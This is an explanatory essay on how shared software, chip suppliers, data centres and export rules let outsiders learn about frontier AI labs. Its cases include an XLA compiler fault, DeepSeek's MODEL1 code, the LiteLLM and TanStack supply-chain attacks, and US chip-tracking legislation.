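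Under certain conditions, though, XLA compiled the approximate version incorrectly, and it returned completely wrong tokens. This depended on the model and on how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed a related problem, in which the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and had added a workaround that happened to hide the deeper fault too. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

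The fault meant that Claude sometimes missed the obvious next word. InfoQ reports that it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was hard to diagnose because it overlapped with two other faults and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers' complaints didn't point to any one cause.

Anthropic stopped the harm without outside help by going back to its earlier code and then switching to the exact version of top-k, which ran slightly slower. But only Google could properly repair the compiler for its own chips, so Anthropic's engineers worked with the XLA team at Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. If dependence on shared software ever forces a lab to reveal its secrets, this seems like the kind of case where it would.

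Google needed to learn very little to repair the bug. Anthropic published a short program that made the compiler fail. One programmer quoted by InfoQ complained that the program only printed its results and was not a proper automatic test, but that was enough, because the compiler team only needs to see an operation produce a wrong answer. It does not need the model, its training data or the customer's prompt. Outsiders learned that Anthropic used XLA and approximate top-k, but nothing about what its next model could do.

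A fault that appears only when tens of thousands of chips work together may be impossible to reproduce in a short program. But even a full description of it would reveal more about the size of a training run than about the quality of the model.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, and public complaints prompted the investigation. A lab with a secret model would not have had that help. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests in more places.

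### What maintainers can see

Most of the time, nothing breaks and nobody files a report, so the maintainers of an open-source package have to rely on poor, indirect signs of who is using it.

Public software repositories such as PyPI, which hosts Python packages, count downloads. A large company usually copies a package once to a private server (a mirror) and installs it on its machines from there, so the repository counts one download however many machines use the package. A tiny start-up that downloads its packages again every time it tests its code may add thousands to the count. A frontier lab's use of a package may therefore barely show up in the download counts, even though they indicate how popular the package is overall.

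Some programs send usage data to their developers. By default, vLLM sends an anonymous message that includes the type and number of chips it is running on and the general design of the model. This information would be useful if it came from a frontier lab. But a user can turn the messages off with one setting, and a cluster with no outside connection can't send them. A lab that wanted to keep its work secret would surely take one of these precautions.

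When vLLM joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees several open-source AI projects, the foundation announced that the engine had over 1,000 contributors and more than 46,500 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, which hosts its code. The foundation could also list the Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon chips that vLLM supports, because the code for supporting them is public. These figures are good evidence that many people are interested in vLLM and improve it, but they don't show which companies run it or which models those companies run on it.

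Contributions to open-source projects reveal more about a lab than downloads do, because the contributions are public. If an engineer at a lab adds support for an unusual kind of memory, other developers can reasonably guess that the lab needs it. However, the lab chooses whether to submit the change.

### MODEL1

In January 2026, DeepSeek's public code gave outsiders an early look at an unreleased model. Gülen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* that an update to FlashMLA, the company's library of attention kernels, mentioned an unfamiliar name, MODEL1, 28 times across 114 files. TechNode noted that the name appeared alongside "V32", the code's name for DeepSeek V3.2, suggesting that MODEL1 was a different design rather than a revision. DeepSeek did not comment. It released V4 about three months later, on 24 April.

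Much of what developers learned from the code was about memory. A language model stores some numbers for each token it reads, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. With long texts, this cache can take up a great deal of a chip's memory. PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* compared the old code with the new. Each cache entry took 656 bytes for V3.2 and 576 for MODEL1. The new code also fixed the length of an entry at 512 numbers and allowed for an additional cache. Other developers noticed changes to how the code handled FP8, a format that uses one byte per number, and support for two generations of Nvidia chips.

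These details make it very likely that MODEL1 was V4. According to DeepSeek's later report, V4 stores 64 of the numbers in each entry, which track a token's position, in a two-byte format and the rest in FP8, which uses one byte per number. If an entry has 512 numbers, those 64 take 128 bytes and the other 448 take 448 bytes. The total is 576 bytes, the same as in the January code, leaving aside a few extra values that set the scale of the FP8 numbers.

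The leak revealed an impressive amount of technical detail but was still a poor guide to the model. In January, someone estimating V4's memory use from the size of a cache entry alone would have predicted a saving of 12 per cent, because entries shrank from 656 bytes to 576. The actual saving was 90 per cent for V4-Pro, the larger model, when it read a text of a million tokens. V4 merges the entries of many tokens into one, so it needs far fewer of them. The additional cache hinted that something else had changed, but the size of an entry could not show how many tokens would share it.

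Other guesses about V4 were only partly right. Developers speculated that it might include either of two ideas from recent DeepSeek papers: mHC, a new way of passing information between a model's layers, and Engram, a memory system that looks up stored facts. mHC was among the main changes DeepSeek announced with V4, but Engram was not. A widely reported launch date in mid-February was also wrong by more than two months.

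The code also could not show how capable V4 would be. It did not include the number of parameters (1.6 trillion for V4-Pro) or indicate the quality of the training data. Gülen mentioned reports that DeepSeek employees had found V4 better at coding than models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these were based on accounts of internal tests, not on FlashMLA. The reports now look rather optimistic. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) reported that V4-Pro beat every rival on three of about two dozen published tests. DeepSeek itself placed V4-Pro slightly behind the best closed models on public tests of longer tasks, such as writing software with tools.

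### Could public code expose a model meant to stay secret?

DeepSeek was going to release MODEL1 publicly anyway. It lets anyone download its models, and users need code to run them. The company therefore had a good reason to publish kernels for V4, and doing so only made the release somewhat less surprising.

Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. More than a month earlier, its engineers submitted code for the models to Transformers, a public library that many people use to run open-weight models. Anyone who followed the library could learn that Qwen3 was coming and some details of its design. As with V4, the developers were preparing the software for future users.

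In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The security company Halborn (2026) explains that the code got out through a map file in a public software store. A map file links a finished program's compressed code to the readable original to help programmers find mistakes, and it should not normally go out to customers. The leak let outsiders read how Claude Code worked. But Claude Code sends requests to a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so the leak did not expose the model.

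Halborn also reports that unauthorised users ran Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Of these four cases, this one gave outsiders the best chance to judge capability, because they could try the model. But they did not learn about the model from shared code, and Anthropic had already announced it.

None of these cases revealed a model that its maker meant to keep internal. A few cases are only weak evidence that this never happens, but there is good reason to expect it to be rare. Developers add a model to public software so that other people can run it. If a lab intends to use a model only on its own machines, it can keep the necessary code in a private fork. Public code will therefore tend to reveal models that are about to be released, but not those that labs plan to keep internal.

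An engineer who sends a correction upstream might still forget to remove an internal name, or might include a setting that makes sense only for a much larger model than the lab has announced. Outsiders would notice quickly, as they did with MODEL1. But a lab can prevent most such mistakes by having a second person read each change before it goes out, so a government or a rival couldn't count on them to learn about internal models.

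### When someone tampers with the package

So far, the information has left labs in code they published on purpose or by mistake. Shared software can also give intruders a way in. In a supply-chain attack, someone adds malicious code to a package that many organisations trust, and each of them installs it as if it were a routine update.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects applications to AI services from many companies. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it that collected passwords and access keys. Programmers found the code and removed it within hours, but LiteLLM typically gets millions of downloads a day, according to the security firm Snyk. One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to create training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

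Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that thieves might also have obtained datasets belonging to Mercor's customers and information about those customers' secret projects.

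The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, investigated.

If the thieves did get this material, they reached the part of a lab's work that public software doesn't reveal. A request for 10,000 worked examples in tax law shows that a lab wants its model to get better at tax law, and the instructions to the experts may show how it judges answers. A rival could use both, though the request doesn't show how well the model did after training. In the earlier calculation, such a theft lowers *s*, the advantage a lab gets from its private ideas, by passing some of them to competitors, but it does much less to inform the public about what the lab has built.

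The attack also shows how little maintainers know about their users, even when a package turns out to be dangerous and they need a list of everyone who installed it. Halborn warned that some organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack might not have realised it. If a company can run a compromised package without knowing it, an outside inspector is unlikely to be able to work out from the public record what software the company runs.

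OpenAI was affected more directly two months later, after attackers tampered with TanStack, a popular set of open-source packages for building web applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the malicious code reached two employees' computers. From there it got into some of the private code repositories those employees could access and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and asked everyone who used its Mac applications to update. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

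OpenAI depended on TanStack, and an outsider used it to get further inside the company, briefly, than any maintainer or auditor could have by asking. But the intruder was a criminal looking for passwords. Someone who breaks into a lab may keep what they find, sell it or demand money for it, and has little reason to give the public an accurate account of an unreleased model. Regulators therefore can't rely on break-ins to inspect labs.

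*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM again in October 2026, using stolen access tokens. Labs have begun to protect themselves by adopting new versions of public software more slowly. After an earlier incident, OpenAI began introducing a setting that makes computers wait for a set time before installing a new version of a package, so that other users can find problems first. The two computers in the TanStack attack had not yet received this setting. Waiting to install every update also delays genuine fixes, unless someone checks the urgent ones by hand.

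## Chips and data centres: what suppliers can see and withhold

Chips are a supplied input, because a lab cannot copy them and soon falls behind if it stops receiving new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If OpenAI had received no new chips from the start of 2025, its old ones would have kept running, but it would have ended the year with less than a quarter of the computing power it actually had.

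### From the chip factory to the power line

The supply chain begins with a chip designer, which for most frontier labs is Nvidia, Google or Amazon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits on silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other companies build the chips into servers and supply the switches and cables that let thousands of chips work on one model. A data centre operator installs the machines and buys or generates the power.

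| Supplier | What it can observe | What it cannot observe | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders, fault reports, sometimes a model sent for tuning | Where resold chips end up, what they compute | New chips, software updates, repairs |
| Chip manufacturer | The design and quantity of each chip | Which lab will use a given chip, and for what | Factory capacity |
| Maker of factory machines | Which factories have its machines, and their condition | Who will use the finished chips | Machines, parts, servicing |
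| Memory maker | The type and amount of memory ordered | The models that will run in it | Memory |
| Network supplier | The size and layout of a cluster, faulty links | The meaning of the traffic | Switches, cables, corrected software |
| Cloud company or data centre operator | The customer, its chips, hours of use, power draw and breakdowns | Normally, the purpose of a job and the quality of the result | Access to the machines |
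| Electricity company | The site and its demand over time | Which program is using the power | Power, new connections |

Suppliers near the start of the chain learn of new hardware early, but they know little about who will use it. Withholding supplies also takes a long time to do any harm, because chips already in data centres keep working. But some of what they supply is continuous, such as servicing for chip-making machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict both the sale and the servicing of these machines in China. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines there rather than face an outright ban. The dispute over servicing suggests that chip factories can't do without it.

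The website that published Faisal's article also reported in December 2026 that Amazon was negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix over memory for Trainium4, a forthcoming AI chip. The winner of that contract will have a fair idea of how many chips Amazon plans to make, but will not learn how many Amazon will rent to Anthropic or what Anthropic will do with them.

Cloud companies can observe training much more directly. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results before continuing. Meta's engineers reported that this made a data centre's power demand jump by tens of megawatts while they were training Llama 3. An operator can therefore probably tell a large training run from a service that answers customers' questions, where demand changes more smoothly. But the pattern is much the same whether the model is turning out well or badly.

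A data centre operator could try to look inside the machines in its building, but it has strong reasons not to, including its contracts and the customers it would lose if anyone found out. Customers can also encrypt their data and, on some chips, keep it protected while it is being processed.

Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Google and Amazon both rent chips to Anthropic while developing their own models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. So xAI knows quite precisely how much computing power a rival gets from its Memphis data centres. It could refuse to renew the lease, but it would lose the rent. Hanson had this kind of shared interest in mind when he wrote about interdependence.

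### Measuring a lab from outside

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI reported that the data centres it rented had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs and speeds of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of older and newer ones.

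Epoch estimated the world total from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then, some of which were not yet installed. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11 per cent of them. If they take six months, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 14 per cent.

Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 imply a broadly similar figure. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those might add a quarter to OpenAI's total, or half at most. Epoch describes all these numbers as more tentative than its usual work.

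Outsiders can estimate roughly how big OpenAI is, but only because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch had to combine the known size of an Amazon campus in Indiana, reports of Anthropic's cloud bills and an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch concluded that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents.

Google's AI computing power is even harder to track. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company. It says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, shares the rest with uses such as recommending content. Epoch could not tell whether DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI. A secret project at Google would be hard to detect by watching hardware, because the company could move a few hundred thousand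 chips from one use to another without ordering anything, constructing a building or asking for more electricity.

### A large cluster could be doing almost anything

An outsider who knew exactly how many chips a lab used for research would usually be wrong to assume that most were training its next model, as *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, but only 9.6 per cent of it went on final training runs, the ones that produce the models a company releases. The rest paid for experiments of many sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

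Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year on computing for research, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, with 12.3 per cent on final runs. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the estimated number of operations used to train each released model, assuming that chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The results are rough. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent.

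About a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to training the models it released. A hidden model that cost as much to train as all the released ones together would have used only a ninth of the other $4.5 billion. Someone who saw the total computing bill but no list of jobs could not have detected it.

The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix a fault or decide what to try next. A cloud company also sees more than a yearly total, and might notice one job occupying tens of thousands of chips for two months. But that job could be a final run, a large experiment or a model that the lab will abandon.

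### The model that Nvidia did not get

Chip designers sometimes see the model itself. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, a Reuters story from February 2026, explains that AI developers typically give Nvidia and AMD early versions of major models so that the chipmakers' engineers can optimise the software before launch. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's staff, but two unnamed sources said it gave Nvidia and AMD no early version of V4 and gave Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, a head start of several weeks. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* names a second Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon.

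Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek reportedly departed from the usual practice. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst, thought the move was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. None of the companies confirmed the story, so its details are less certain than the usual practice itself.

Early access is the one routine contact through which a hardware supplier can learn about a model's capability directly, because an engineer with a working copy can test it on hard problems. It is a poor safeguard, though, since the lab chooses who gets the model and when. DeepSeek seems to have lost little by not giving Nvidia early access. Its own kernels already supported two generations of Nvidia chips in January, and The Standard quotes Bajarin as saying that AI coding tools have cut the work of adapting software to a chip "from months to weeks".

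A lab has even less need to share a secret model, because the model only has to run on the lab's own machines. If the lab did want help from Nvidia, it could send an untrained copy filled with random numbers. A model's speed depends mostly on its size and structure, so engineers could use the copy to work out how to make the model run faster without finding out what the trained version can do.

### Ways to depend on suppliers less

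The main ways labs can reduce their dependence on suppliers are to use chips that they or their partners design, buy from several suppliers, or own their data centres. Labs were using all three approaches by May 2026, when Epoch AI described their arrangements.

| Lab | Main chips | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own TPUs | Mostly its own |
| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, Nvidia | Rented from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI |
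| OpenAI | Nvidia | Rented, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google among its suppliers |
| xAI | Nvidia | Mostly its own |
| Meta | Nvidia | Mostly its own, with some rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |

Google has gone furthest in reducing its dependence on chip suppliers. Because it designs its own chip, the TPU, it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's chips, report faults to Nvidia's engineers or show them its models. It still needs TSMC or a similar manufacturer, and it buys memory from the same few companies as everyone else. Those suppliers know the least about what a lab is doing, so relying on them poses the least risk to Google's secrecy.

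Anthropic uses the same TPUs, but Google designs them, often owns the building they are in, and had to repair the compiler fault that spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025. Renting TPUs makes Anthropic less reliant on Nvidia but more reliant on Google, a competitor. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing a chip with Broadcom and planned to begin installing it in the second half of 2026. This gives OpenAI more control over the design, but Broadcom, the manufacturer and the memory makers will all know roughly how many chips it orders.

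Using several suppliers mainly weakens each one's power to withhold chips. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would lose a great deal of computing power but could carry on with Google's and Nvidia's chips. Replacing the lost capacity would be slow, because supply is tight and each new type of chip needs its own kernels and testing. Epoch AI reports that tight supply raised chip rental prices by about 30 per cent in 2026. Using several suppliers also means that no single one sees all of Anthropic's work, but OpenAI's memo still gave a figure for its overall size.

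A developer that owns its data centre has no landlord who could end the lease or watch the machines, but the building is, if anything, more conspicuous. Epoch knows a lot about xAI's Colossus sites, for example, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. New sites also need lenders. In December 2026, a story on the website that carries Faisal's reporting described TeraWulf's plan to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a 401-megawatt data centre in Kentucky for Anthropic. Prospective buyers of the bonds can therefore find out the tenant, the state and the power capacity, but not which models Anthropic will train there.

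### Finding out where a chip is

A chip designer may not know which country its chips are in after they are sold. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Earlier that year, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model in mainland China on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, apparently in breach of export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this and say that it had used Huawei's chips.

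A supplier can check roughly where a chip is by timing a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that its maker built in. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, unless someone has extracted the key and put it in a machine nearer the server. A chip with no internet connection won't reply, which is suspicious but does not show where it is.

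CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged this method more robust than stock-keeping software or video inspections. It recommended that a certified third party run the servers and that inspectors visit sites to follow up suspicious results. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. CSET expected the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned of significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

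In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his claim. His account became more believable on 30 November, when, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

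The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, had also agreed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement.

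The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be a location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. This is a reasonable worry, and Commerce could deal with it by requiring inspections at short notice.

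The more important limit for frontier labs in the United States is that the bill covers only chips sent to foreign countries. A lab could train a secret model in Indiana or Tennessee without its chips having to report anything. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. A lab would then still need permission to use chips it already owned, which would make them much more like a supplied input.

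### Asking a chip what it is running

Location checks cannot distinguish a chip that is training a dangerous model from one that is forecasting the weather. Remote attestation is meant to help. When a machine starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. A remote checker confirms the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of known programs. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprints do not match.

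Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered attestation, a signed statement of the chip's own basic software and security settings. To cover the training program as well, the checker also needs a signed statement from the server's main processor, usually an Intel or AMD chip. Companies can buy these parts, but the parts do not yet form a system that a regulator could use to learn what a frontier lab is training.

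A fingerprint is useful only to someone who recognises it, so an inspector would first have to examine the lab's private code or trust someone who had. Even then, a matching fingerprint would confirm only that the lab was running the code it had shown. The inspector would also need signed records of the data and the length of the training run, and would have to test the result.

Labs also physically control any machines they own. In 2025 university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secrets from a server's memory. With the keys from that memory, they could forge statements from Intel and AMD processors and make unprotected work on Nvidia chips appear protected. Attestation is therefore more convincing when someone other than the lab guards the machines.

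At present, customers mostly use attestation to check that a rented server's protections are on before they send it private data, so that the cloud operator cannot read the data. This lets a lab hide more from the operator. The Chip Security Act would not change that, because it is meant to detect chips that have gone to the wrong country. No US law yet requires a lab to prove what its chips are computing.

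### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The US government has recently required some data centres to find out more about their customers. For years its export controls covered chips but not their remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to official advice from 2009, repeated in 2014, that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

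The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

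Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is fewer than the 1,024 chips used for the fully open Olmo 3 model and a tiny fraction of what OpenAI rents. The rule adds together data centres that function as one, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them. It also applies if a data centre starts with other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

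To comply, operators must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies if the exporter reports the shipments. Officials will therefore learn more about who rents large clusters abroad and where American companies send chips, but almost nothing about the models that American labs train at home.

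The rule mostly depends on facts that a cloud company can check, such as a customer's parent company and the number of chips it rents. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because the Bureau does not consider them the same threat to national security. To apply this exemption, someone has to know what the customer is computing. That may be hard to tell from outside, since the systems that choose what people see on Instagram are also large transformers, as Epoch AI points out. Unless cloud companies look inside their customers' jobs, they will have to rely largely on what customers tell them.

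## When firms build their own tools and when they share them

A lab can replace software much more easily than chips, because it can write the software itself. Even so, labs use a lot of public code and sometimes release their own. When a lab publishes a tool or contributes changes to a public project, it shows outsiders part of its work. How often it does so depends mostly on the benefits and drawbacks for the lab.

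### Build, adopt or fork

Suppose a lab needs a program that restarts training when a machine fails, and a good public one exists. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Writing its own would take ten engineers two years, while installing, testing and adapting the public one would take two engineers three months. The lab's own version would therefore take 20 engineer-years of work instead of half of one, so it would have to be much better to be worth writing.

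The difference shrinks once the lab creates a fork by changing the public program to suit its own machines. If the program's developers make 1,000 changes a month, spread evenly across the code, and the lab has altered 2 per cent of it, about 20 changes a month will affect code the lab has altered. If each takes a day to fit in, that is a full-time job for one engineer. A lab that has altered 20 per cent of the code has 200 of these changes to fit in each month and needs ten engineers. In two years it will have spent as much on its fork as it would have cost to write the program from scratch.

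The lab can put off dealing with most of the public changes, but catching up gets harder the longer it waits. OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* describes how this happened to OpenStack, a large open-source project for running clouds. Companies made sensible improvements for their own use and never sent them back, so the versions drifted apart, usually without a public quarrel or an announced fork. According to the article, this drift "compounds fast" at PyTorch's scale.

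Sending the changes upstream spares the lab most of this work, because the public developers will then usually keep its code compatible as they change the software around it. Other users, who are likely to need the same things, will also run the code, find faults and add features. Mark Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation, told The Stack in *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* that on hard technical problems "almost everyone's trying to solve the same set of problems". But this means rivals will also find the lab's code useful.

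### A tool to share and a tool to keep

In this example, the lab has two tools of its own. One restarts crashed training jobs, which every lab needs to do. The other is a set of kernels for an unusual kind of attention that makes this lab's models cheaper to train. The table shows what the lab would gain or lose in a year by publishing each one.

| Effect of publishing (invented figures, $ million a year) | Restart tool | Attention kernels |
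|---|---|---|
| Upkeep that outsiders take over | +3 | +1 |
| Faults that outsiders find and features they add | +4 | +1 |
| Cleaning up the code and answering questions | −2 | −3 |
| Advantage lost when rivals use it | −1 | −20 |
| Total | +4 | −21 |

The lab should publish the restart tool and keep the kernels private. Rivals will benefit from the restart tool, perhaps as much as the lab does, but they already had something similar, so the lab's lead hardly changes. Outsiders would contribute little to the kernels because few have a model that the kernels fit. Publishing the kernels would also reveal part of the model's design, as DeepSeek's FlashMLA code did with MODEL1.

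The 20 in the table depends on how long rivals would otherwise take to find the same trick. If they would need only a month, publishing would lose the lab a month's advantage, worth about $1.7 million, and the total would rise to −2.7. The lab would still keep the kernels private, but only because publishing them would be more work than it's worth. An outsider who knows the kernels are private can't tell whether the lab is protecting a valuable secret or just hasn't bothered to clean them up for release.

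A developer of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, also wants other companies to run its models well. If that is worth $10 million a year, the total rises from −$2.7 million to +$7.3 million, and the developer should publish the kernels.

### How much firms share

Real firms seem to divide their code this way. Henkel (2006), in *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, studied embedded Linux, the versions of the Linux operating system that run inside devices such as routers. In a sample of 268, firms had on average published about half of the code they had written, though they were not obliged to, and had protected the rest. In return they got informal help from other firms. The share published varied widely between firms, and Henkel could only partly explain this variation by the kind of firm and its reasons for publishing.

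Frontier labs may well share less than half of their changes. Under Linux's licence, a firm that sells a device containing an altered version must offer the altered source code to its customers. PyTorch and vLLM have permissive licences without this condition. Even Linux's licence doesn't require a lab to share its changes if it runs the altered software only on its own machines, because it isn't distributing a copy to anyone.

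In another paper, Henkel modelled two firms that need the same two technologies to different degrees. In the model, the firms sometimes publish voluntarily, and a rule requiring them to publish can leave them with better products and higher profits than secrecy would. This result is encouraging for sharing between, say, a chip company and a lab, which mostly compete in different markets. It less clearly applies to two labs selling similar assistants to the same customers.

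Another way to measure dependence is to estimate the cost of doing without shared code. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to do this in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). According to The Stack, they used a 2022 census of open-source software and scans of nearly nine million websites to identify which packages firms use. They counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard formula to estimate how many hours programmers would need to write it again.

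Rewriting every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each firm had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The larger figure is very uncertain, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. In *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, Whitacre (2024) thinks the study is fundamentally flawed and points out that the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open source, sponsored it.

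The smaller figure is the relevant one for a single lab, and it is less than the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A rich lab could therefore, in principle, pay for new versions of all the popular packages in the study, and it needs only a fraction of them. The estimate leaves out operating systems and years of upkeep, and the lab would also have to find many good programmers. Still, it suggests that frontier labs use public software because it saves them money, and that they could afford to give up much of it if they had a strong enough reason.

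### Who works on PyTorch

Meta controlled PyTorch until September 2022, then handed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named a board with members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anyone could use and alter PyTorch before and after the handover, but Meta could no longer decide its future alone.

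*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers. In each, the company running the project wrote about 80 per cent of the changes made by companies, and outside companies wrote the rest. Osborne and colleagues also describe earlier research on gatekeepers, the one or few developers at a company who decide what code and information it will share. If a lab has gatekeepers, outsiders who follow its contributions see only what the gatekeepers have approved.

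Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tested what the handover changed. They followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and recorded whether each one changed PyTorch each month. They compared people at chip makers with people at other outside companies, such as cloud providers and app developers.

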